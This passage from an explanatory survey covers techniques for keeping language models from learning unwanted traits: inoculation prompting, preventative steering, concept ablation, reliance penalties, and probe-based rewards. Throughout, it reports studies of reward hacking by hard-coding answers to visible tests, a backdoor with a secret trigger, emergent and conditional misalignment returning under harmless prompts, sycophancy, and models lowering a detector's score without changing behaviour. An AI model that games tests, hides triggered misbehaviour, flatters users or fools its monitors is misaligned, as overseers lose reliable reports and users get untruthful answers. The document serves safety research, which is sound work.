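In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (points where the network reads, writes or computes a number) and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

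Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction is stronger evidence that the circuit is understood than a plausible label would be.

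These were among the easiest cases. Each took a researcher about a day. Circuits for harder tasks contained components that also had other functions. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

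One suggested way around the computing demands of sparse models is to train one alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark. A second edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. A company might build such a sparse model only for a narrow subject like deception, which would need less computing power than covering everything the ordinary model does.

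*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparsity does not let developers choose which concepts a model learns. For example, the researchers did not plan for a neuron that detects quotation marks, and had to find it after training.

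### A fixed vocabulary or a probe

A probe on an ordinary model needs labels for only one concept, and a developer can fit it after training. Steerling-8B needed both a complete list of concepts and labels for more than a trillion tokens before training began. The concept module is a smaller burden. It makes up about 4% of the model's parameters, and that share would shrink in a larger model.

One clear advantage of the named units over a probe is that their direct contribution to the output is known. This helps only if the concept of interest has a named unit. Nearly all of Steerling-8B's named concepts are topics, and 38% of them belong to science. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only 8 concern alignment. To find a fault that is not among them, a developer would have to search the unnamed units or fit a probe, as with any other model.

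## Does supplying a concept during training keep the model from learning it?

Developers can supply an unwanted trait themselves during training and remove it afterwards, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. This doesn't require redesigning the model, but developers must be able to describe the trait or find its concept direction. *Inoculation prompting* supplies the trait through an instruction, and *preventative steering* supplies it by adding its direction to the model's activations. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) instead removes the trait's direction during training.

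### Asking for the unwanted trait

Suppose a model's training answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters, but its developers want it to learn only the capitalization. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, without changing the questions or answers. They fine-tuned the model as usual, then removed the instruction.

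They tried this by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths problems and testing it on general requests. Without the instruction, the model learned both to answer in Spanish and to use capitals. With it, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals, although it learned to do so less well than before. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the team added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

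Tan and colleagues also used the method against *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. A model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this spread for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and eccentric tastes in art and music. But the models still learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

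Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to reduce the narrow behaviour itself. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When they added an instruction during training to write code that passes only that test, the model cheated less and solved more problems than when trained without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the language C#, worked much worse.

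The second dataset that Wichers and colleagues used resembled Waterbirds. It contained restaurant reviews, and those that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings while the others always had low ones. When they told the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings, it relied on this shortcut less afterwards. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. In a third test, four of five instructions to be rude made the model less abusive than training on the same data without them. But the wording could matter a great deal. In a test on sycophancy, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective.

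Anthropic has used inoculation prompting when training its production models with reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, though the models still learned to hack.

### Adding or removing a direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025 in their work on *persona vectors*, which are concept directions for character traits. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *Inoculation Adapters* as follows. A language model writes five pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and 50 questions likely to bring out the trait. The model to be trained answers each question ten times under each instruction. A judge keeps the pairs of answers in which only one shows the trait. For each pair of instructions, the researchers compute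 the difference of means between the two kinds of answer. The direction v is the average of the five differences.

During fine-tuning, they add this direction at one layer, for every token:

h ← h + αv,

where h is the activation and α sets the strength. They stop adding it once training ends.

CAFT, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in the same year, starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run. The researchers compare the model's activations before and after that run and find the few directions along which they changed most. A person or a language model reads the texts that score highest on each direction and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept. The researchers then fine-tune the original model again, this time replacing each activation at the chosen layers with

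h ← h − QQᵀh.

The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. For example, suppose Q has a single column, (0.8, 0.6). The activation (4, 5) has a component of 6.2 along that direction. The formula subtracts 6.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.96, 3.72) and leaves (−0.96, 1.28), whose component along the direction is 0. The removal stops after training.

### Why the model need not learn a supplied trait

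In the study that audited the Dolci preference data, Bhalla and colleagues also offer a common explanation for inoculation prompting and preventative steering. They start from training that maximises the reward minus β times a KL penalty. The best possible model for that goal is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and r is the reward. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one with the trait and one without. Then

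new odds = old odds × exp((r_with − r_without)/β).

Suppose the starting model shows the trait 20% of the time, so its odds are 1 to 4. If β is 1 and the answer with the trait earns 2.77 more reward, the target odds are exp(2.77), or about 16, times the starting odds. That makes them 4 to 1, or 80%. In ordinary training, the weights have to change enough to multiply the odds by 16.

Suppose that a prompt or an added direction multiplies the odds by 16 on its own. The model is already at the target, so training doesn't need to change the weights to produce the trait. When the developers remove the prompt or direction, the odds return to 1 to 4. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the trait. If the prompt or direction multiplies the odds only by 4, training must change the weights to supply the other factor of 4, and the finished model shows the trait half the time. The prompt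 or direction therefore has to evoke the trait strongly to keep the model from learning it.

The argument holds only if adding the prompt doesn't change the target. In supervised fine-tuning, the data determine the target, so it stays fixed. But if the developers also gave the prompt to the reference model in the KL penalty, the formula would multiply the prompted odds by 16 again, and the weights would have to learn the trait in full. The argument also treats the reward as a sum of separate terms for independent concepts. Finally, it assumes that whatever the weights learn has the same effect with and without the prompt. Training doesn't enforce this, because the model always sees the prompt during training.

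There is some direct evidence that evoking the trait matters. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues tested, instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, then found that "You are Bob" worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. The same method had a weaker effect with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

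The fifth case fits the theory poorly. None of the instructions made the Qwen 2 model cheat before training, yet they protected it well. They may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples. Or the model may have learned during training to cheat only when given the instruction.

Ablation needs a different explanation, because removing a direction makes the trait less likely during training. If it lowers the odds in the example to 1 to 16, the weights have to multiply them by 64 to reach the target, so training pushes harder towards the trait. But ablation can block one way of producing it. The removed direction has no effect on later layers, and the gradient passes back through the same formula, so it doesn't push earlier weights along that direction. The model must then fit the data in some other way, which the developers hope will be the behaviour they want.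 As with McGrath's pirate directions, though, the model may learn another way to represent the trait.

### Five implanted traits

Bhalla and colleagues tested the explanation on Llama-3.1-8B by adding five unwanted traits to its training data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and working goblins into the conversation. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts and replaced 5% of the preference data with pairs in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. These changes taught the model all five traits. In the goblin experiment, half of the model's answers to one set of test questions mentioned goblins.

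The researchers then repeated the preference training with several methods, including inoculation prompting and steering along a difference of means. Both substantially reduced the traits, though the amount varied by trait. The researchers did not test ablation. The conditions were favourable because they had chosen the traits and could generate clean examples of each.

The methods worked less well on faults that were already in the data. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning heavy formatting, neither steering nor inoculation prompting worked as consistently as deleting the relevant tokens, and both had the same side effects on other kinds of formatting. Inoculation prompting also did not consistently help when they tried to restore refusals of harmful requests, which preference training had weakened, and they left it out of those results.

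Steering caused a different problem there. Bhalla and colleagues first used it to suppress refusal in the chosen answers, so that the model would have to learn more refusal. After training, adding the original refusal direction had less effect on the model's behaviour. A refusal direction recomputed from the trained model also had less effect, though the drop was smaller. They think the model may have learned to bypass the intervention. Steering on the rejected answers, some of which were refusals that the data discouraged, worked better and left the direction more usable.

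### Traits that a prompt cannot evoke

Developers can only ask for a trait they know about. Auditing the data may help them find such traits, and the description does not always have to be precise. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a secret trigger appeared. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" without naming the trigger largely prevented this. Instructions that did not mention a trigger at all were much less effective.

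A model may also be unable or unwilling to show a trait on request. Riché and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it to the model, froze it, trained a second adapter on the actual task, and then discarded the first. If the theory is right, supplying the trait through the frozen adapter should reduce how much the second adapter learns it, just as a prompt does. An adapter with random weights had almost no effect, which supports the theory.

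Three tests compared the methods in cases where prompts fail. In the first, the training answers were in French written in a letter-shifting cipher, and the model was supposed to learn the French but not the cipher. The model could not use the cipher on request, so a prompt could not supply it. In the second, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the model refused to produce. The third used a model that had never been trained to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods, and CAFT was slightly better. Preventative steering worked in two of the three tests, and the adapters did well in all of them.

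Across nine tests, the adapters gave the best combinations of learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering came next, and CAFT did worse on average. The margins of error were too wide to show how large the differences are. Riché and colleagues were testing their own method, but they gave prompting and steering an advantage by reporting the best of three versions in four of the tests. Their version of CAFT took its directions from the inoculation adapter, so its results may not match those of the original. The simplest adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait than it did with prompting or steering. Ward and colleagues found that GRAFT beat both prompting and steering on reward hacking, but their comparison did not include these adapters.

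### What preventative steering leaves behind

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on answers full of invented facts, with and without preventative steering. They measured how much each model made things up and how often it complied with harmful requests from a standard test.

| | Hallucination score with strongest steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with strongest steering |
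|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering barely reduced hallucination on Llama and left most of it on the other two models. Sycophancy ended lower than hallucination on two of the three. Stronger steering might have removed more hallucination, since the strength only went up to 3, and Riché and colleagues found that 5 worked better than 1.

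The change in harmful compliance was much larger, though unintended. Training on invented facts seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and steering counteracted much of that. On another test, however, the two Qwen models still complied with between a quarter and two fifths of unsafe requests. Scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single training run.

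### When the behaviour comes back

A model trained with an inoculation prompt may learn to show the trait only when something in its input resembles that prompt. Tan and colleagues noticed that the instruction "You write secure code" could bring back broad misbehaviour in a model they had inoculated against it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then made these models misbehave, but had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

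In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, without naming him, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. After ordinary training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, excluding one model in which the inoculation had failed. The models gave the name at substantial rates even when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between models. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time.

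These experiments mostly used training answers written by a different model. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the model presumably learns from its own answers, which the prompt has already made likely. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then training it on those answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer caused broad misbehaviour. The inoculation prompt itself still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training data. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Training on written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

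Other remedies can hide misbehaviour in the same way. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, it seemed well behaved on ordinary questions. But when insecure code made up a fifth of the data, the model misbehaved in 22.3% of answers to prompts that asked for a code-like format. Inoculation can still be worth using because it often removes the behaviour from ordinary use, but developers who run only the usual tests may wrongly conclude that the trait is gone.

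Inoculating the model earlier in training does not avoid this. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the prompts used a new token, whose meaning the model had to learn, instead of describing the trait in ordinary words. Mentioning a quarantine in the test prompt still raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and mentioning a sandbox or a simulation also raised it.

Activations may help developers find the prompts that bring a trait back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of harmful advice with the malicious-assistant prompt. The resulting models misbehaved in 1.2% of answers with no system prompt and in 48.1% with the original one. For many other prompts, the researchers recorded the activations just before the model began its answer and compared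 them with the average over the inoculated training examples. The more similar they were, the more the model misbehaved (rank correlation 0.89). Similarity between the texts of the prompts was a weaker predictor (0.67). In a test with capital letters, similarity of activations predicted which prompts restored the habit (0.90), but similarity of wording did not (−0.24). These correlations do not show that similar activations cause the behaviour.

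Once developers know a trigger, they can try to train it away. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it does without it. Inoculation adapters may avoid the problem more directly, because developers delete the part that supplied the trait, and users can't restore it with a prompt. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers for the simplest adapter in three tests where inoculation prompting had created several. An automated search also found none in the two tests where they ran it, though they consider this weak evidence. A more flexible adapter, which learned more of the wanted trait, did create some new triggers.

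## Can training stop a model from relying on a concept it still represents?

A *reliance penalty* is meant for cases where a model unavoidably represents a concept, or needs it for something else, but should not use it for a particular decision. An example is the résumé screener that can infer gender but should not use it. Supplying or ablating a trait during training doesn't suit these cases, because it is meant to keep the model from learning the trait. The penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with how strongly the output responds to the concept. Training can then lower the loss by making the output stop depending on the concept, while the activations still encode it.

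Fel and colleagues set out a family of these penalties and tested them on image and language models. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) had already used one on image classifiers. One of their networks treated a shirt collar as evidence that a person was not blonde, because the training photographs included many dark-haired men in suits. Older methods penalised a network for using pixels that someone had marked by hand, but a concept direction can also represent something with no particular place in the image, such as its overall brightness.

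### Measuring how the output responds

Imagine splitting a network at one layer. The layers up to that point turn an input into an activation z, and the rest, called the readout, turns z into a score s(z), such as the score for "waterbird". Let v be a concept direction of length one. If z moves a small distance along v, the score changes at the rate

∇s(z) · v,

where ∇s(z) lists the slope of the score for each number in z. This is the *Gradient* form of the response. The *Gradient × Input* form also multiplies by how far the activation already extends along v:

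(∇s(z) · v) × (z · v).

In either case, the developers square the response, average it over the training examples and add it to the loss:

L = task loss + λ × average of (response)².

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on this loss requires the slope of a slope, which standard software can compute with a second backward pass.

A readout with two weights shows when the penalty disappears. Let s(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b and v = (0.8, 0.6). The slopes are just w₁ and w₂, so the Gradient response is

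w · v = 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂.

With w = (1, 1), the response w · v is 1.4 and its square is 1.96. With w = (3, −4), the response is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The penalty is zero exactly when w · v = 0, which means the weight vector w is perpendicular to v. Moving z along v then doesn't change the score.

For Gradient × Input, the activation z = (4, 5) gives z · v = 6.2. With w = (1, 1), the response is 1.4 × 6.2 = 8.68, which is how much of the score comes from the concept. The average squared response is (w · v)² times the average of (z · v)². The average of (z · v)² is above zero as long as the activations vary along v, so the average squared response is also zero only when w is perpendicular to v.

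When several solutions fit the labels equally well, the penalty can determine which one training selects. Suppose z₁ encodes the bird and z₂ the background, and in every training image both are 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Any weights (w₁, w₂) that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). With v = (0, 1), the Gradient penalty is λw₂², which is smallest at w₂ = 0, so training selects (1, 0), however small λ is. Fel and colleagues prove that this holds for linear readouts whenever one of the best-fitting solutions does not use the concept. Otherwise, λ sets a trade-off between accuracy and reliance on the concept.

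Most readouts are not linear, and a slope only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the concept score passes 5.3, and all the examples score near 2.8 or 7.8. The slope is zero near both scores, so both penalties are zero even though the output depends entirely on the concept. Another form, *Shuffle*, would reveal this dependence because it replaces an example's concept score with one from another example and measures how much the output changes.

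### A bird classifier with no counterexamples

For their first experiment, Fel and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images, in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. Training on the worst-performing group, as Sagawa and colleagues did, can't help because the dataset has no images of waterbirds on land to weight more heavily.

They started from DINOv2, an existing image model from Meta, and added a small classifier. To find the background direction, they placed 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaged the difference between each pair of activations. Nobody had to say which birds were waterbirds. They then trained the whole network with a penalty at DINOv2's last layer, recomputing the direction every 100 steps because the background can move to a direction the penalty doesn't cover. (Dreyer and colleagues avoided this by freezing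 all the layers up to the penalised one.)

The test used 256 new birds, each shown on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background was 51.6%. With the penalties, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

Half of the images in the 64 pairs show a bird on the "wrong" background, so the pairs supply some of what the training data lacked. The method doesn't need bird labels for these images, but it does need pairs in which the background changes and the bird stays the same. These are easy to make by pasting birds onto landscapes, but comparable pairs are harder to find for most real shortcuts.

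### Which direction to penalise

A penalty works only if v is the direction in which the concept moves the activations, and an accurate probe may point in a different direction. In the earlier example, harmfulness changes only the first of two activations, but the best probe points along (1, −1) because subtracting the second activation cancels the effect of a request's length. A penalty along that direction is zero for the readout w = (1, 1), even though the readout's score still rises by 1 for each unit of harmfulness. The difference of means points along (1, 0), and a penalty along that direction pushes w₁ to zero.

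Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same divergence in real image classifiers. They added concepts such as a timestamp to images to measure how the activations moved. The weights of a linear classifier were better at separating images with and without the concept, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction at every layer they tested. In a two-dimensional example, rescaling one activation was enough to turn the classifier's direction away from the concept. In a separate paper, Dreyer and colleagues report a cosine similarity with the true direction of over 0.9 for an equivalent of the difference of means, and under 0.6 for directions from several kinds of classifier. The two papers share most of their authors, so they are evidence from one group, though one independent of Goodfire.

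Fel and colleagues then compared the resulting penalties on the birds, this time without changing DINOv2. With Gradient × Input, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalty used the difference of means and about 80% when it used a probe's direction. A direction chosen only for how well it predicted the background did worst, at 61% to 63%. Such a direction tends to follow activations that vary little, while the classifier can still use the background through activations that vary a lot.

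The difference of means worked about as well as many directions near it, and it takes only a subtraction to compute. A direction that gave slightly more weight to highly variable activations did about 1.5 points better with one of the two readouts.

The concept direction can also be wrong if the two groups of examples used to compute it differ in some other way. If the team had computed it from the training images, where bird and background always match, the direction would have included information about the birds. The penalty would then have discouraged the classifier from using the birds' features, which it was supposed to learn.

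### Ignoring the concept or erasing it

When Fel and colleagues kept DINOv2 frozen, the penalty could only change how the classifier used the background. All seven forms of the penalty they tried raised worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the original probe still detected the background as well as before. Methods that removed the background from the activations were about as accurate, but reduced the original probe's accuracy to near chance.

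The results varied more when training could also change DINOv2. With the penalty at the last layer, the original probe's AUROC stayed near 1 under the Gradient form and two related forms that add random noise, but fell close to 0.5 under the most accurate forms. Under Gradient × Input, a refitted nonlinear probe also failed, which suggests that the last layer no longer encoded the background.

This can happen because Gradient × Input is a product, which training can shrink in two ways. The later layers can stop responding to the concept, which makes ∇s(z) · v small, or the earlier layers can stop representing it, which makes z · v small. The Gradient form does little to encourage the second change, because z · v does not appear in it.

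Developers can block that route by treating z · v as a constant during backpropagation, much as gradient routing does with activations. The team tested this by letting through varying amounts of the gradient for z · v. Small amounts left the background readable, but above a certain level the original probe abruptly failed. It failed sooner when the penalty was stronger.

The choice of layer also mattered. Moving the penalty to an earlier layer of DINOv2 lowered worst-group accuracy, which ranged from 85.9% for Gradient × Input to 93.8% for Shuffle. The original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 1 for all forms of the penalty.

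A bird classifier can lose its representation of the background without harm, but an assistant needs its concept of harmfulness. Its developers would have to choose a form of training and a layer that preserve this concept, then check that the model still represents it.

### Letting a language model find the shortcut

In the bird experiment, the researchers knew what the shortcut was. They also tried having a language model find a shortcut in chest X-rays, where the classifier's task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

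Fel and colleagues took 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. They ran the images through an existing, frozen chest X-ray model and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They picked the 120 features that best separated the two groups. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays on which it was strongest, with the relevant areas highlighted, and had the model score from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be spurious.

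They tried two sets of instructions. In the first, they explained that every patient with a pneumothorax in the training data also had a drain. This led to 24 features for drains and other tubes. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked only for cues that were not themselves evidence of the disease. This led to 38 features, including ones for tubes, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

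The researchers then ranked 600 other X-rays by how strongly they activated the chosen features. They paired X-rays from the top of the ranking with X-rays from the bottom, separately for patients with and without the disease. The average difference between the paired X-rays gave one direction, and the researchers added other directions along which the pairs differed. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains appear on different sides and in different positions, or because the data contained several shortcuts.

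| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3% |
| Ordinary, with penalty along one direction from human drain labels | Most of the way to balanced data |
| Ordinary, with penalty along the language model's directions | Equal to or above balanced data for several forms, including Gradient and Gradient × Input |
| Balanced data | 56.0% |

A language model given no information about the drains could find directions this useful, which is encouraging, but the process still relied on human labels. Half the patients in the 600 X-rays had drains, both among those with the disease and among those without it, and assembling such a set requires knowing who had a drain. The team also used worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions, which requires the same knowledge. A hospital that had not noticed the problem with drains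 would have neither the balanced set of X-rays nor the labels needed to measure worst-group accuracy.

The test was also small, with 25 patients in each of the four groups, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. An accuracy of 56.0% is only slightly better than guessing between two answers, so matching it does not make a model a usable diagnostic tool.

Features from a sparse autoencoder can also limit a penalty to certain situations. Fel and colleagues wanted a classifier to recognise golf balls by the tee when one was visible and by the ball otherwise, so they applied each penalty only to images where the relevant feature was active. When there was a tee, covering it lowered the classifier's score for "golf ball" by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a classifier trained to rely on the ball, the score fell by about 50% when the ball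 was covered and did not fall when the tee was covered.

### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking data

A language model is sycophantic if it agrees with users instead of telling the truth. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied how this arises in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They asked the model factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with remarks such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The 7-billion-parameter version switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

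The preference dataset, Dolci, contains almost no examples that appear to teach sycophancy. Only 11 of its about 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gives in in those pairs. In pairs where just one answer endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced the problem to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered the rate to 0.6%. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers caused less than half the usual increase, so much of the effect comes from the contrast between the two models.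 This resembles subliminal learning, but it happened in a real training pipeline.

Filtering did not help, even when Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most strongly to the behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a filter might have to delete most of the data.

Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the pairs to contain a sycophantic answer, and more of those answers were rejected than chosen. When the researchers used their own sycophancy direction to select and remove 30,000 pairs, sycophancy fell only slightly.

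To build that direction, they gave the model pairs of replies to the same objection, one that apologised and gave in and one that stood firm, and took the difference between its mean activations on the two kinds of reply. Adding or subtracting the direction while the model ran could move the rate of sycophancy between 0% and 90%, which is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour.

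During preference training, the penalty applied to the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. The model could still learn to favour the chosen answers, but it was penalised if the margin depended on the sycophancy direction. With Gradient × Input, sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, while the average score on six general tests rose about as much as it did with ordinary preference training.

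Preventative steering along the same direction worked moderately well. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and a change to the reward reduced sycophancy, but also reduced the benefits by a similar share, much as a lower learning rate would. Fel and colleagues suspect that those methods work only when the trait is visible in individual examples.

The shuffle and noise forms of the penalty also failed here, although both had worked on the birds. In theory, all the forms favour the same solution for a linear readout. This evidently gives little guidance about which form to use on a language model, so a developer has to try several. The penalty's strength also needs tuning, although values between 0.1 and 1 were enough at every size tested.

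The results were similar for OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B. The result for the largest model is the least certain because ordinary preference training had increased its sycophancy less.

To find out what the penalty changed, the team copied parts of the 7B model trained with it into the one trained without it. Copying five consecutive layers that ended at or just after the penalised layer reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, with almost no loss on the general tests. Single layers after the penalised one contributed nothing. So the penalty changed how the earlier layers produced the signal, rather than mainly teaching the later layers to ignore an unchanged signal, as the idea of reliance might suggest.

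The model still represented sycophancy in some sense. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe separated the test examples perfectly. But the test was easy, because the examples were stock replies such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" and "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response". Almost any language model would encode the difference between those sentences, so these results are weak evidence that a probe could detect that the model was about to give in.

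The sycophancy test has another gap. It begins with questions the model has answered correctly, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. Developers would also need to test whether the model accepts a correction when it has made a mistake.

Developers who generate their own preference data may have a simpler option. Blank and colleagues suggest pairing answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for instance by having a judge pick the better and worse answers from a large pool of models. Tülu 3, another open model, used data of that kind, and its sycophancy fell slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the answers with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the same training more than doubled sycophancy.

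## Can an internal detector supply the reward?

The sycophancy penalty used pairs of answers that existed before training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers during training, and developers can run a detector on each one and use its score to raise or lower the reward. The warning about optimisation pressure applies directly here, because a better score increases the reward even if the model's behaviour does not improve.

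### Two ways to lower a detector's score

Suppose a detector gives each answer y a score c(y), which is high when the answer looks like cheating, and developers want to lower the average score. A model with weights θ writes each answer with probability π_θ(y), so the average is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · c_θ(y).

The score has the subscript θ because the detector reads the model's own activations, which depend on its weights. A change in the weights can therefore change both factors, and the product rule gives

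∇J = Σ_y c_θ(y) · ∇π_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y) · ∇c_θ(y).

The first term changes how often the model writes each text, while the second changes the score of a fixed text. Fel and colleagues use this split to compare ways of training on a detector.

If a model cheats 40% of the time, and the detector gives cheating answers a score of 5 and honest ones a score of 1, the average score is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. If the model cheats only 30% of the time, the average falls to 2.2. But the average also falls to 2.2 if the model still cheats 40% of the time and its activations shift so that cheating answers score 4.

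Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Because ∇π = π · ∇log π, that term equals the average of

c_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)

over the answers the model writes, which the training algorithm can estimate from a sample. It treats each score as a plain number and ignores how the weights produced it. To include the second term, developers have to backpropagate through the detector into the model's activations.

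Even without the second term, the same answer may get a different score later in training, because every update changes weights that the model uses for all its text. Developers can prevent this with a *frozen copy*, a saved version of a model that they never update. The model in training writes the answer, and the frozen copy reads it and supplies the activations. A given text then always gets the same score, so the model can raise its reward only by writing something different. It may still find text that scores well for the wrong reasons.

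*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen model in this way to train another model to write practice tasks, with a probe that scores how useful each task would be. It also warns that a probe may classify test examples accurately but still give nearly the same score to everything the model in training currently writes. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between rewards, so the model would learn almost nothing from such a probe.

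### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to train the open model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. A stronger model with web search can check claims, but using it on every answer in a training run is expensive. So they used the stronger model only to label examples, then fitted probes to predict its labels.

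Gemma first answered long questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. The team used these labels to fit one probe that finds claims as Gemma writes and another that estimates whether a claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model receives a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it and to write a suitable reply.

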